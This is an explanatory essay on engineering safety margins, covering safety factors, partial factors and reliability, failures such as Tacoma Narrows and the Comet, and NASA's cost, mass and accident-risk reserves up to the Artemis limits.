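
Suppose a beam has an average strength of 150 and carries an average load of 100, so the ratio is 1.5. Strength varies from beam to beam with a standard deviation of 10 percent, or 15. If the load also varies by 10 percent, its standard deviation is 10. The gap between strength and load then averages 50, with a standard deviation of √(15² + 10²), or about 18.

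The beam fails if the gap falls below zero, which is 50 ÷ 18, or about 2.8, standard deviations below the average. If both quantities follow bell curves, the chance of failure is about 0.3 percent. If the load varies by 20 percent instead, the standard deviation of the gap is √(15² + 20²), or 25. Zero is then two standard deviations below the average, and the chance of failure is about 2 percent, eight times as high as before, even though the ratio is still 1.5.

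Real structures are much safer than this beam because designers apply the factor to the greatest expected load, not the average one, and assume a low strength. Even so, knowing the factor alone is not enough to work out how likely a structure is to fail.

### Partial factors

Modern code writers work backwards from an acceptable chance of failure to the safety factors needed to achieve it. For ordinary structures, the target in the Eurocodes, Europe's structural design standards, is about 5 in 100,000 over 50 years, according to *Calibrating partial safety factors in line with required reliability levels*. That corresponds to a gap of about 3.9 standard deviations, which engineers call the reliability index.

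They then split the safety margin into separate partial factors for loads and materials. In the Eurocodes' simplified method, the design strength is 0.8 × 3.9, or about 3.1, standard deviations below the average strength, and the design load is 0.7 × 3.9, or about 2.7, standard deviations above the average load. Because the weights 0.8 and 0.7 are fixed, a committee can set the factor for concrete without knowing whether the concrete will carry snow or lorries.

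The beam's design strength is 31 percent below its average strength, so the designer divides the average by 1.45. The design load is 27 percent above the average load if loads vary by 10 percent, and 55 percent above it if they vary by 20 percent. To meet the target, the beam's average strength must therefore be about 1.85 times the average load in the first case and 2.25 times in the second.

Better knowledge of how a structure fails can justify a smaller safety factor. *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas* (Slobbe, 2022) compared two formulas for the shear strength of reinforced concrete. The Eurocode formula, slightly modified, needed a factor of 1.53. A formula that predicted test results more accurately needed only 1.36, and let designers count on about 13 percent more strength for the same target reliability. The Eurocode's existing factor was about 20 percent too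 low.

Countries can also choose some of their own factors. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) found that some of these choices give less reliability than the European target requires. Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025) report in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* that the targets are under review for the next generation of Eurocodes.

### What a factor is meant to cover

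Engineers disagree about which errors a safety factor allows for. This table shows how two groups of NASA engineers treat the five purposes on Hansson's list.

| Source of failure | Zipay and colleagues | Raju and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Higher loads than foreseen | Covered | Not covered |
| Worse materials than foreseen | Not covered | Ordinary variation only |
| Imperfect theory of the failure | Not covered | Limits of the analysis only |
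| Unknown ways of failing | Not listed | Not covered |
| Human error | Not covered | Variable workmanship only |

Engineers can measure how loads and materials vary, but their estimates of how likely extreme values are still depend on the probability curve they assume. If the beam's strength and load both vary by 10 percent, switching from bell curves to lognormal curves changes its chance of failure at a ratio of 1.5 only from 0.28 to 0.20 percent. At a ratio of 2, the chance changes from about 4 in a million to less than 1 in 2 million. Hansson notes that there are often too few tests to tell such curves apart.

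The disagreement matters because several teams may each rely on the same factor. Suppose a part has a factor of 1.5, but the loads on it are 20 percent higher than expected, the stress under those loads is 15 percent higher than the analysis predicts, and the metal is 10 percent weaker than assumed. The part could survive any one of these errors, but together they require a factor of 1.2 × 1.15 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.53, which is more than it has.

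Zipay and colleagues argue that the safety factor is there to cover unexpected loads. They accept that the extra strength sometimes saves a badly made part, but they regard this as luck. In 1985, an example of unexpected loads occurred when a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, with forces of up to 5g, before the captain regained control. The factor has not always been enough, and they list airliners that broke up in thunderstorms and severe turbulence.

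### Factors or calculated probabilities

Advocates of probabilistic design would replace the safety factor with a calculated chance of failure. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that a single factor has no engineering significance, since strength and load both vary. Raju and colleagues write that designers who use standard factors cannot tell which parts of a vehicle are most likely to fail, so they may add weight without making the whole vehicle safer. The beam example supports both criticisms.

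Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, reply that engineers should use probabilities to set priorities and compare safety measures, but that safety factors are indispensable against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. Wortman and Kee (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety*, make a similar case for nuclear plants, where a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) leaves out undiscovered ways of failing.

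As with Hansson's lifeboats, a probabilist can answer that the calculation should allow for its own errors. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, says that the probabilistic method should in principle handle all the uncertainties, but notes that engineers still add other protections. *Safety Factors and Probability in Structural Design* (1969) had already proposed a compromise that combined an allowable risk with a separate factor for incomplete knowledge, though someone would still have to choose that factor by judgement.

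A safety margin can protect against a cause that nobody has identified, as an incident at the South Texas nuclear plant showed in 1995. The reactor's 57 control rods had passed their tests after the last refuelling, but when the reactor shut down automatically, 3 of them stopped a few inches short of the bottom. Wortman and Kee explain that radiation had made the fuel assemblies prone to buckling, a problem engineers had not known could occur in that type of reactor. The reactor still stayed shut down because its designers had provided more shutdown capacity than it needed.

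### The Tacoma Narrows bridge

The first Tacoma Narrows bridge, a suspension bridge in Washington State, opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November in a wind of about 42 miles per hour. Its designers had allowed for the steady sideways pressure of much stronger winds. But the deck was narrow and very flexible, and when it began to twist, its motion changed the force of the wind on it so that each swing grew larger.

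Extra strength against steady wind pressure would not have stopped this motion. The deck needed to be stiffer and shaped so that wind could not set it moving as easily, so the engineers of the replacement bridge gave it deep open trusses and gaps in the roadway.

A probability calculation that considered only steady wind would have done no better. The hazard was partly known, since wind had wrecked a suspension bridge at Wheeling in 1854, but designers had not understood how it could destroy a modern deck. Many earlier bridges were less vulnerable because they were heavier and stiffer. Designers removed that weight and stiffness because their calculations showed no need for them. This weakens the argument that safety factors waste material, because material that looks unnecessary in a calculation may protect against something the calculation omits.

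### The Comet airliner

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, had a generous safety factor. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident de Havilland DH-106 Comet 1 G-ALYP, Sunday 10 January 1954* records that its cabin was designed for 2.5 times a reference pressure, when the rules required 2. De Havilland also tested a section of the cabin for fatigue, the gradual cracking caused by repeated loads, and the section survived 16,000 pressure cycles. In 1954 two Comets broke up in flight after only 1,290 and 900 cycles.

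De Havilland had already used the same section for a strength test, at up to twice the working pressure. A letter in IMechE's *Readers letters* explains that this relieved the concentrated stress around the windows and other openings. The overload permanently stretched the metal there, and when the pressure dropped, the surrounding metal compressed it, which slowed the growth of cracks. The Comets in service had not been overloaded in this way. Stresses around their window corners were also much higher than anyone had expected, according to *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* by the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

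After the first of these crashes, engineers made changes to address every cause they had imagined, but they had not imagined fatigue in the cabin (Aerossurance, *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*). The second crash came about two weeks after flights resumed.

The factor of 2.5 applied to a single high pressure, not to thousands of ordinary ones. Hansson notes that engineers can use a separate factor for fatigue, such as the ratio of a structure's design life to its actual service life. But de Havilland's test overstated the cabin's life more than twelvefold, so any ordinary factor based on it would have been too small, and a probability based on it would also have been wrong.

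In these cases, a safety factor helped against an unexpected cause only when that cause reduced the same quantity the designers had increased. Rejected wire reduced the strength of the Brooklyn cables, and the stuck rods reduced the reactor's shutdown capacity. The factors didn't help at Tacoma Narrows, where the designers had allowed for the wrong kind of wind load, or on the Comet, where they had allowed for the wrong kind of pressure load.

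### Protections that do not depend on the cause

Safety factors are one of several ways engineers guard against failures they have not identified. In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) found 24 principles in the safety literature and sorted them into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves (which include safety factors), safe fail and procedural safeguards.

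Replacing a flammable material is an example of inherently safe design, and it works whatever might have started the fire. However, the substitute may have hazards of its own. Where a process needs a dangerous substance, engineers may be able to run the process at a lower temperature and pressure.

Redundancy means providing more than one way to perform a function. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) tells aircraft designers to assume that any single component may fail on any flight, however unlikely that seems, and to ensure that the failure would not be catastrophic. Designers have to consider what would happen without the component, but not predict why it would fail.

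Backups give less protection if one cause can disable them all. If a pump and its backup each fail independently on 1 flight in 10,000, both will fail on 1 flight in 100 million. But if contaminated fluid also stops both pumps on 1 flight in a million, the risk of losing both is about a hundred times higher. Designers therefore keep systems apart and sometimes give them different designs. Hansson gives the example of Sweden's planned nuclear waste store, which surrounds copper canisters with clay deep in rock. If the copper fails for some unknown reason, the clay may still hold the waste.

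A backup can also fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a main pump and its backup each fail on about 1 flight in 10,000, and mechanics check the backup only every 1,000 flights. On average, the backup then has about a 5 percent chance of having already failed, so both pumps will be out of action on about 1 flight in 200,000, even without a shared cause. US rules allowed regulators to certify aircraft in which a hidden failure could combine with one other failure to cause a disaster, until the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) tightened them.

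A system fails safely if a failure leaves it in a harmless state. A train with a dead man's handle stops when the driver lets go, whether the driver has fallen asleep, fainted or jumped out. An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, so its designers have to make sure it can keep flying after a failure. The US rules in eCFR's *Airworthiness Standards* include a section on damage tolerance, which is the ability of a cracked structure to carry its loads until an inspector finds the crack. Damage tolerance protects against cracks whose causes nobody predicted, if they grow slowly enough and in places where inspectors look.

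## Holding money, mass and time in reserve on a project

Backups, inspections and extra strength all cost money, and many add weight. Project teams hold back some money, mass and time from the start so they can still make such changes later.

### Contingency and management reserve

Contingency covers identified risks, so a team can calculate it from a list of them. Suppose a $100 million waterworks has a 1 in 4 chance of losing its pump supplier, which would cost $8 million, and a 1 in 2 chance of needing deeper foundations, which would cost $6 million. The expected costs are $2 million and $3 million, giving a contingency of $5 million. Management reserve covers unforeseen work, which can't be listed, so estimators often just choose a percentage.

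Different people usually control the contingency and the management reserve. According to the National Academy of Construction's *Contingency vs. Management Reserves*, the project manager has full authority to spend contingency when an identified risk occurs but does not control the management reserve.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, nearly reverses these terms, as Rothwell (2026) points out in *A Review of Management Reserves in U.S. Government Construction Cost Estimation*. In the GAO's cost guide, contingency is money that the government holds for unknowns outside the contractor's control, and management reserve is money that the contractor holds for known uncertainties. Anyone judging a "10 percent management reserve" therefore needs to know what it is for and who can spend it.

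Rothwell's main example is Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington State. Estimators compared four plans for treating its most radioactive waste and added a 40 percent management reserve and a 15 percent contingency to each. In the most expensive plan, these additions came to $6.8 billion of a $20 billion total. Two of the plans left out a complex pretreatment plant, so Rothwell would have expected them to need a smaller management reserve.

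### NASA's confidence levels

NASA bases its reserves on probabilities instead of a fixed percentage. When it approves construction of a project costing more than $250 million, it sets two budgets. The "management agreement" is the money and time the project manager controls, and the "agency baseline commitment" is the larger amount NASA promises Congress it will not exceed. Managers above the project hold the difference. NASA calls this reserve money "unallocated future expenses", meaning costs it expects but cannot yet assign to a task. The project manager also holds some.

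A project's joint confidence level is the probability that it will meet both its budget and its schedule. Under NASA's *Funding Agency Baseline Commitment and Management Agreement Guidance* (2025), the agency baseline commitment should normally have a joint confidence level of 70 percent. The management agreement should have at least 50 percent, unless a senior official approves less. If a project had an 80 percent chance of meeting each target and the two were independent, its joint level would be 64 percent. In practice it would be somewhat higher, because delays cost money, so projects that miss one target tend to miss the other.

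A simplified example considers cost alone. Suppose the cost follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 1,000 and σ = 0.3. The 70th percentile of a bell curve is 0.524 standard deviations above the average, so the 70th percentile of the cost is:

1,000 × e^(0.3 × 0.524) ≈ 1,170

The project manager gets 1,000 and headquarters holds a reserve of 170. In the 30 percent of cases where the reserve is not enough, the average shortfall is about 260, more than the reserve. In *Calculating a Project's Reserve Dollars from its S-Curve (cost distribution)*, Greenberg (2018) pointed out to fellow cost estimators that a 70 percent budget indicates how often a project will overrun, but not by how much.

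The reserve also depends heavily on σ. *Programmatic Risk Analysis and the JCL* (Prince, 2018) quotes Air Force guidance that the standard deviation for space systems is typically 35 to 45 percent of the average cost early in a project. Values in that range would raise the reserve to between 195 and 250. Greenberg's own illustration has a median of $1,060 million and a reserve of only $67 million, which implies a σ of about 0.12.

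### Does the reserve cover unknown causes?

That depends on where the spread comes from. NASA's *JCL Overview Brochure* gives four inputs to the calculation: the schedule, the costs, a list of known risks, and the uncertainty in each cost and duration, which "can capture additional unknown risk". If analysts take that uncertainty from the overruns of past projects, it includes surprises that nobody had listed. If they ask engineers how much each known task might vary, the estimate probably leaves out most of those surprises. After reviewing 22 projects, the NASA Office of Inspector General thought the policy was helping but said it did not fully address unknown unknowns.

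Suppose the analysts in the example have allowed only for known causes, and there is also a 1 in 10 chance that an unlisted cause will add 500 to the cost. The chance of staying within 1,170 then falls from 70 percent to about 64 percent. Headquarters would need a reserve of about 237 to get back to 70 percent, and even that would cover less than half of the 500 if the unlisted event happened.

### Mass and power margins

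Spacecraft designers manage mass in a similar way because a rocket can lift only a limited mass. They start with the mass of the current design and add a growth allowance, the increase they expect as each part matures. The rocket's remaining capacity is the margin. If the design weighs 1,000 kg, the growth allowance is 150 kg and the rocket can lift 1,320 kg, the margin is 170 kg, or 17 percent of the current mass.

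The growth allowance corresponds to contingency, and the margin to management reserve. Goddard Space Flight Center's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025), the standard at one of NASA's main spacecraft centres, describes the margin as being for "unknown unknowns". The margin must exceed these levels:

| Stage | Mass margin | Power margin |
|---|---|---|
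| Early concept studies | 15% | 25% |
| Concept development | 15% | 20% |
| Preliminary design | 10% | 15% |
| Final design and fabrication | 5%, then 2% | 10% |
| Assembly, testing and launch | 0% | 5% |

Goddard calculates power margin as a share of the power available, so at the concept stage engineers may plan to use less than 750 of a spacecraft's 1,000 watts. The margins shrink as the design progresses because there is less left to discover. By final assembly, engineers can weigh the actual parts, so they no longer have to estimate the mass, but the spacecraft still needs spare power for surprises in flight.

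An allowance that shrinks on a timetable suits surprises that appear during design and testing. It would run out too early for a hazard that appears only in use, as the reserve for a slow-acting disease did under the Bornhuetter-Ferguson method.

### How growth in one part spreads

A heavier part needs a stronger and therefore heavier support. Karpati, Hyde and colleagues give an example in *Resource Management and Contingencies in Aerospace Concurrent Engineering*. A 1,000 kg telescope sits on struts that must weigh 20 percent of what they carry, so the struts weigh 200 kg. If the telescope might grow to 1,250 kg, the struts need to weigh 250 kg, and the platform beneath them must also be stronger. In the paper's full example, designing the supports for the heaviest likely equipment raises the estimated mass of the whole system from 1,960 kg to 2,189 kg, before any allowance for growth in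 the supports.

Allowances can multiply without anyone noticing when each team adds to the previous team's figure. Suppose the radio team adds 30 percent to the data rate it has to handle, and so picks a larger radio that uses 30 percent more power. The power team then adds 30 percent to the radio's consumption. The power system is now 1.3 × 1.3, or 1.69, times as large as the original estimate required, and the team designing the radiator may add more. Karpati and colleagues consider this right when growth in one part causes growth in the next, and wasteful otherwise. Goddard limits the problem by holding the margin for unknowns in one pool for the whole mission, so that teams do not each add their own.

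Margins can also be larger than they need to be. Karpati and colleagues report a comparison of worst-case predictions with readings from 209 temperature sensors on seven Goddard missions. On average, the readings were 16°C cooler than the hot limit engineers had designed for. They suggest that smaller margins could free money for more missions, at a higher but manageable risk to each. However, readings from only seven missions are weak evidence about rare events.

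### Cost growth and the size of reserves

*Using Historical NASA Cost and Schedule Growth*, by Bitten, Emmons and Freaner, covers forty NASA science missions from the 1990s and 2000s. Development costs grew by an average of 27 percent beyond the initial budget, which already included a reserve. The median growth was 16 percent and the largest was 150 percent. Only five missions had no growth in cost or schedule. Trouble with scientific instruments was the most common internal cause of growth, and late rockets were the main external cause.

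They found reserve figures for 18 of the missions. The reserves ranged from 10 to 30 percent, and they saw no relationship between reserve size and later cost growth. The National Academies' *Findings and Recommendations from Primary References*, an appendix summarising earlier research, lists three studies that found "no discernable correlation" between planned reserves and cost performance.

Reserves may still be useful despite this finding. Managers may give larger reserves to riskier projects, which would hide any benefit. The samples are also small, and cost growth varied far more than the reserves did. But the finding is evidence against the idea that a standard percentage makes a project safe. One recommendation in the appendix is to replace blanket percentages with reserves matched to each project's risk.

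Bitten and colleagues recommended a total cost reserve of 33 percent. The project would hold 19 percent, which had been enough for some well-planned missions, and a higher level of NASA would hold the other 14 percent. They also proposed a schedule reserve of 19 percent for the project, or ten weeks per year of development, plus 5 percent held at the higher level. The rule of thumb had been one month per year.

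The 14 percent comes from missions with flexible launch dates, excluding those whose costs grew by more than 40 percent. The researchers excluded these 14 of the 32 missions because they assumed the original plans had been unrealistic. With all 32 included, costs grew by an average of 33 percent on top of an average reserve of about 19 percent, which would point to a reserve of over 50 percent. The researchers hoped this figure was wrong, because it would mean that NASA could not predict its costs with any certainty. That is a poor reason to reject it, since a manager who cannot tell in advance which plans are unrealistic needs a reserve that allows for them.

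### Results since the 70 percent policy

NASA adopted the 70 percent policy in 2006, and the National Academies' *Powering Science* (2017) found that cost growth then fell. By 2016, average development cost growth for major projects was about 1.3 percent, excluding the James Webb Space Telescope, whose costs had grown much more. But projects were also using fewer critical new technologies, an average of 2.3 each in 2016 compared with 4.9 in 2009, so the policy may explain only part of the drop.

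In the latest figures, one project accounts for most of the cost overruns. GAO's *NASA* (2026), published in July, covers 18 major projects in development, three of which reported overruns totalling $501 million in the past year. The Orion crew capsule accounted for $261 million of that, or 52 percent, and an upgraded version of the Space Launch System rocket for most of the rest. Orion also accounted for about $3.5 billion, or 73 percent, of the projects' $4.7 billion in overruns since NASA set their baselines. These totals may be incomplete, because NASA was still reviewing the estimates for five of its six Artemis Moon projects.

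Orion's overrun is about half of its $6.8 billion baseline for development. In the worked example with σ = 0.3, an overrun of half the commitment has a probability of about 1 in 33, so one such case among 18 projects would not be surprising. With the σ of 0.12 in Greenberg's illustration, the probability is about 1 in 30,000. An analyst who underestimates the spread will treat an overrun like Orion's as practically impossible.

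### Do people spend a reserve because it is there?

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. Whitley and NASA's Stephen Shinn argue in *The Economics of NASA Mission Cost Reserves* that reserves have this effect. A couple who budget $20,000 for a new kitchen and set aside another $5,000 are more likely to overspend than a couple who would lose their house if they did.

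Whitley tested the idea on 13 NASA missions. Missions with larger reserves in dollars had much larger cost increases, but there was no significant relationship when both were measured as percentages of mission cost. Expensive missions have larger reserves and larger cost increases, so one would expect the dollar result even if reserves had no effect on behaviour. Every mission in the sample had a reserve, so Whitley could not compare them with missions that had none. Twelve of the 13 spent at least their full reserve, which could mean either that they spent it carelessly or that it was too small.

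Removing the reserve also has dangers. Eight of the missions that Bitten and colleagues studied had to launch in a fixed window, often because of the positions of the planets. Their costs grew by only 4.5 percent on average, but NASA lost two of the eight, compared with one of the other 32. The sample is small, but the result fits earlier studies linking schedule pressure to failure. A team with no spare time or money may skip a test to save both.

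The usual remedy is to hold part of the reserve where the project manager cannot spend it without asking, as NASA does with the amount between the 50 and 70 percent levels. Bitten and colleagues wanted strict criteria for releasing this money. If a project doesn't need it, headquarters can give it to another project. But a project sometimes keeps unused money. GAO reports that when the IMAP probe launched three months early in 2025, the project moved $22 million of unused development reserve into its operations budget. A little over half paid for cost increases there, and the rest went into the operations reserve.

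A shared reserve can also be smaller than separate ones. Ten projects like the one in the worked example would need separate reserves totalling 1,700, but if their costs are independent, a shared reserve of just under 1,000 gives a 70 percent chance of covering their combined cost. The saving disappears if one cause affects many projects at once, as faulty processors did with several NASA missions.

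A reserve also needs available money behind it. If NASA cannot fund a project to the 70 percent confidence level, its 2025 guidance allows it to accept a lower level, request more money later, or rely on funds set aside for other work that it could delay or cut back. NASA prefers to avoid the last option. Before using it, NASA's finance office must check that the same money is not already counted as a reserve for another project.

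## Adding a margin to a calculated accident probability

Benjamin and colleagues extend the idea of a reserve to accident risk with their margin ratio. A programme allots part of its risk limit to the hazards in its probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) and leaves the rest for overlooked risk, the combined risk from unknown and underappreciated hazards.

### The division rule

The margin ratio, which is overlooked risk divided by known risk, determines how much of the limit to leave:

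known risk allowed = total risk tolerated ÷ (1 + margin ratio)

Suppose a programme will tolerate a 1 in 40 chance of losing the crew, and its margin ratio is 4, so it assumes that overlooked risk is four times the known risk. Known hazards then make up one fifth of the total, and the PRA may show at most 1 in 200. The remaining 1 in 50 is for overlooked risk. An easy mistake is to divide by 4 instead of 5, which would let the PRA show 1 in 160 and bring the total to 1 in 32, over the limit.

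NASA (2014) included the method in its *System Safety Handbook*, which Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett helped to write. Under the handbook, the organisation buying the spacecraft sets the margin, and the supplier has to show that the known risk fits within what remains of the allowed risk. It matters who sets the margin because a supplier would usually prefer a smaller one.

NASA sets the safety margin at its best estimate of the overlooked risk, rather than at the 70 percent confidence level it uses for budgets, because it thought this risk was too uncertain to justify a high-confidence figure. A programme could therefore follow the rule exactly and still exceed its risk limit.

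### The Shuttle in hindsight

Nobody can measure overlooked risk before a system has flown, so Benjamin and colleagues estimated it in hindsight. Analysts at NASA's Johnson Space Center had used a late version of the Shuttle's probabilistic risk assessment, which reflected the lessons of the Challenger and Columbia accidents, to calculate the risk of each earlier launch with the Shuttle as it was at the time. They calculated a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew on the first flight, in 1981.

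Benjamin and colleagues then estimated the risk a PRA would have calculated if neither accident had happened. To do this, they lowered the probabilities of the two causes, solid rocket motor failure and debris striking the Shuttle during launch. Just before the 25th flight, on which Challenger was lost, the true risk was about five times this lower figure, a margin ratio of 4. Before the 87th flight, it was about three times the lower figure, a margin ratio of 2.

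These ratios depend on the probabilities an earlier analyst would have given the two causes. Benjamin and colleagues used those from the late PRA, by which time NASA had made changes to reduce both risks. An analyst in 1985 might have chosen higher or lower probabilities.

The estimates made at the time were wrong by very different amounts. In this table, the true risk starts at 1 in 10 for the early flights, the figure NASA's inspector general gives, and then follows the percentage changes in the handbook.

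| Year | Basis of the estimate | Estimated risk | True risk, roughly | True ÷ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 1983 | Failure data | 1 in 35 | 1 in 10 | 3.5 |
| 1995 | PRA of some systems | 1 in 131 | 1 in 35 | 4 |
| 1998 | Similar, without linking the systems | 1 in 234 | 1 in 20 | 12 |

A margin ratio of 4 would have turned the 1983 estimate into 1 in 7, slightly too pessimistic. It would have turned even the more cautious 1982 figure into 1 in 200, which is 20 times too low. Benjamin and colleagues therefore apply their ratios only to known risk calculated by a full-scope PRA, one that does not deliberately leave out important sources of risk. NASA had no such PRA for the Shuttle until after Columbia was lost in 2003, so it could not have used the method properly for the first 22 years of flights.

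### New and mature launchers

Benjamin and colleagues also looked at 19 families of rockets that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Of the 75 launches that were among the first five for their family, 21 (28 percent) failed. Of all 3,665 launches, about 7 percent failed.

Known risks also fall as engineers improve a design, so the margin ratio was not necessarily 3 or 4. Benjamin and colleagues allow a factor of 2 for such improvements when they analyse other equipment. The same correction here would put the initial risk at about twice the known risk, which is a margin ratio of 1. For Army equipment such as helicopters and missiles, early failure rates were up to six times the mature rate, which gives a margin ratio of up to 2 after the correction.

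They also studied individual rockets, using the failure rate up to the tenth failure as the initial risk. Atlas, an early American rocket, failed ten times in its first 19 flights, a rate of 53 percent. They put the initial risk at about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, three times for Atlas, and about the same as the known risk for Delta. Delta's designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

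Most of these programmes never had a PRA, so their "known" risk comes from later failure rates, not a calculation. Small differences in reading the data can matter. In the 2014 handbook, Atlas's ratio of total to known risk is about the same as the Shuttle's ratio of 5, but in the 2015 paper it is 3. If total risk is limited to 1 in 40, the highest acceptable known risk is 1 in 200 with a ratio of 5 and 1 in 120 with a ratio of 3.

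### Core melts

The Reactor Safety Study (1975), the first modern full-scope probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. By the end of 2012, commercial reactors worldwide had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three core melts. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the predicted rate. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened in the first 4,000 reactor-years, so the rate over that period was ten times the prediction.

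Three accidents are too few to give a reliable ratio. If the prediction was right, 15,080 reactor-years would produce 0.75 accidents on average, and three or more would happen by chance about 4 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from slightly below the prediction to nearly 12 times the prediction. The prediction was also for US reactors, and only one of the three accidents, Three Mile Island, happened in the United States.

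The result also depends on how Fukushima is classified, which is disputed. Counting it as a known risk, as Benjamin and colleagues do, gives one such accident in about 15,000 reactor-years, close to the prediction. If the risk was instead underappreciated, no accident has come from a known risk, and counting accidents of each type can't give a ratio. Comparing all the accidents with the prediction avoids this problem and gives a margin ratio of 3. Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima's three meltdowns as one accident because they had a single cause. Counting them separately would raise the ratio to between 5 and 6.

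### Choosing a ratio

Benjamin and colleagues combined this evidence into a table for systems that have not yet flown or started operating. They count a design as new if it uses new technology, combines existing technology in a new way, is scaled up beyond what engineers understand, or is tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part quickly affects others.

| Margin ratio | Conditions | Based on |
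|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with evidence that the risk has levelled off | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Molniya/Soyuz after 125 flights |
| About 1 | Mild time pressure at most; safety ranks above cost and schedule; inclusive management; no significantly new design | Delta, first 75 flights |
| About 2 | At least moderate time pressure; cost and schedule rank at least equal to safety; management tends to be hierarchical; new design (possibly a misprint) | Atlas, first 75 flights |
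| About 2 | Significant time pressure; safety ranks above cost and schedule; inclusive management; new design | Shuttle, first 75 flights, if it had already had the improvements made after Columbia |
| About 4 | Significant time pressure; cost or schedule ranks at least equal to safety; management tends to be hierarchical; new design | Shuttle, first 75 flights, with some support from reactors and studies of human error |
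| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure; cost or schedule ranks well above safety; very hierarchical management; new technology or a design scaled well beyond existing knowledge | Molniya/Soyuz, first 75 flights |

The row for Atlas may contain a misprint. As published, it includes a new design, which makes it almost identical to the row for 4. The row makes more sense if a "not" is missing, so that it describes a hurried organisation building something familiar. Anyone assessing a hurried project with a new design would be safer using 4.

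Each condition plausibly matters. A hurried team makes more mistakes, and one method of analysing human error multiplies the chance of error by five when people are constantly short of time. New combinations of parts can fail in ways that tests of single parts do not reveal. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one organisation used metric units and another used imperial ones. Benjamin and colleagues blame that loss on poor oversight of suppliers, but their table of conditions does not include oversight.

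The numbers are much less certain than the reasons. The table has at least four conditions and relies mainly on four families of rockets, so we cannot tell from the data how much each condition contributes. Molniya and Soyuz combined extreme time pressure with new technology and hierarchical management, and any of these could explain most of the 9. The figure for Delta is also higher than the evidence suggests, because its initial risk equalled the known risk, which means a margin ratio of 0. Benjamin and colleagues present the table as a guide to typical margin sizes and recommend using other estimates where those are more appropriate.

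An operator that changes a mature system may need a margin again, despite the zero in the first row. The Shuttle had flown more than 80 times when NASA, to comply with a regulation, stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank. More debris then struck the Shuttle, and the total risk rose by about 80 percent.

### Does overlooked risk rise and fall with known risk?

The rule assumes that halving the known risk also halves the overlooked risk. Benjamin and colleagues justify this by arguing that many safety improvements protect against more than one cause of accidents. For example, after Columbia, NASA began photographing the Shuttle in orbit to look for damage from foam. The photographs could also reveal damage from micrometeoroids, and astronauts could try to repair either kind. After Three Mile Island, better control-room instruments helped operators deal with many types of accident.

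They accept that the argument fails when a fix reduces only the known risk. Suppose the known risk is 1 in 200 and the overlooked risk is 1 in 50, for a total of 1 in 40. Engineers halve the known risk by fitting a more reliable valve. Under the rule, the total also halves, to 1 in 80. But if the valve does nothing about overlooked hazards, the total falls by only a tenth, to about 1 in 44, and the programme would claim a much larger reduction than it had achieved.

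The flight records give some reason to doubt that overlooked risk follows known risk. Known risk fell nearly seven times as fast per flight on the Shuttle as on Molniya and Soyuz, but total risk, most of which was overlooked at first, fell at about the same rate on all of them. If overlooked risk followed known risk, it should have fallen much faster on the Shuttle. This test is not decisive, because engineers were also correcting overlooked hazards as failures revealed them, but it suggests that a programme should not assume its overlooked risk has fallen just because its PRA result has.

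NASA (2014) acknowledged that the margin does not have to be a ratio, but said that using one "simplifies the process". A more cautious approach would be to use the ratio once, to set the overlooked risk at the start, and then lower that amount only for improvements that protect against many causes of failure. For example, if a launch escape system would save the crew in four out of five rocket failures, it reduces the risk to them from both known and overlooked failures. The better valve would lower the total estimate only by the known risk it removes.

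### Mostly underappreciated hazards

Most of the evidence concerns hazards that somebody had already identified. Before the Challenger accident, engineers knew that the rubber seals in the solid rocket motors could fail in the cold, and before the Columbia accident, they knew that foam could damage the Shuttle. Benjamin and colleagues consider both hazards underappreciated. They think that extensive testing and the use of mature technology had removed most of the unknown hazards before the first flight.

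The Shuttle's margin ratio of 4 therefore mainly measures how badly people misjudged hazards they knew about. The ratio is still useful, since an accident is just as bad whether or not someone had warned of it. But it could be too high for a programme that takes warnings more seriously, and too low for one whose technology is so new that nobody knows what to warn about. The hindsight calculation also leaves out any hazard still undiscovered when it was made, so the true ratio may have been higher.

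### The limits for Artemis

NASA's safety advisory panel warned in its 2014 report that the real risk of the Space Launch System and Orion, the rocket and capsule now used in the Artemis Moon programme, could be much higher than the calculated risk, especially on early flights. It called for "a healthy margin". NASA's training slides *Understanding Risk* (2024) still listed unknown and underappreciated risk as a possible part of the total risk.

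In March 2026 NASA's inspector general published the agency's limits on the risk of losing the crew in the first two Artemis Moon landings, which are 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole mission (Spaceflight Now, *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk*). These are the highest risks NASA will accept, not estimates of the risk, although Wall (2026) reported them as estimates in *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* The limit for a 210-day commercial mission to the International Space Station is 1 in 200.

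The division rule would allow these known risks:

| Margin ratio | Operations at the Moon | Whole mission |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 30 |
| 1 | 1 in 80 | 1 in 60 |
| 2 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 90 |
| 4 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 150 |
| 9 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 300 |

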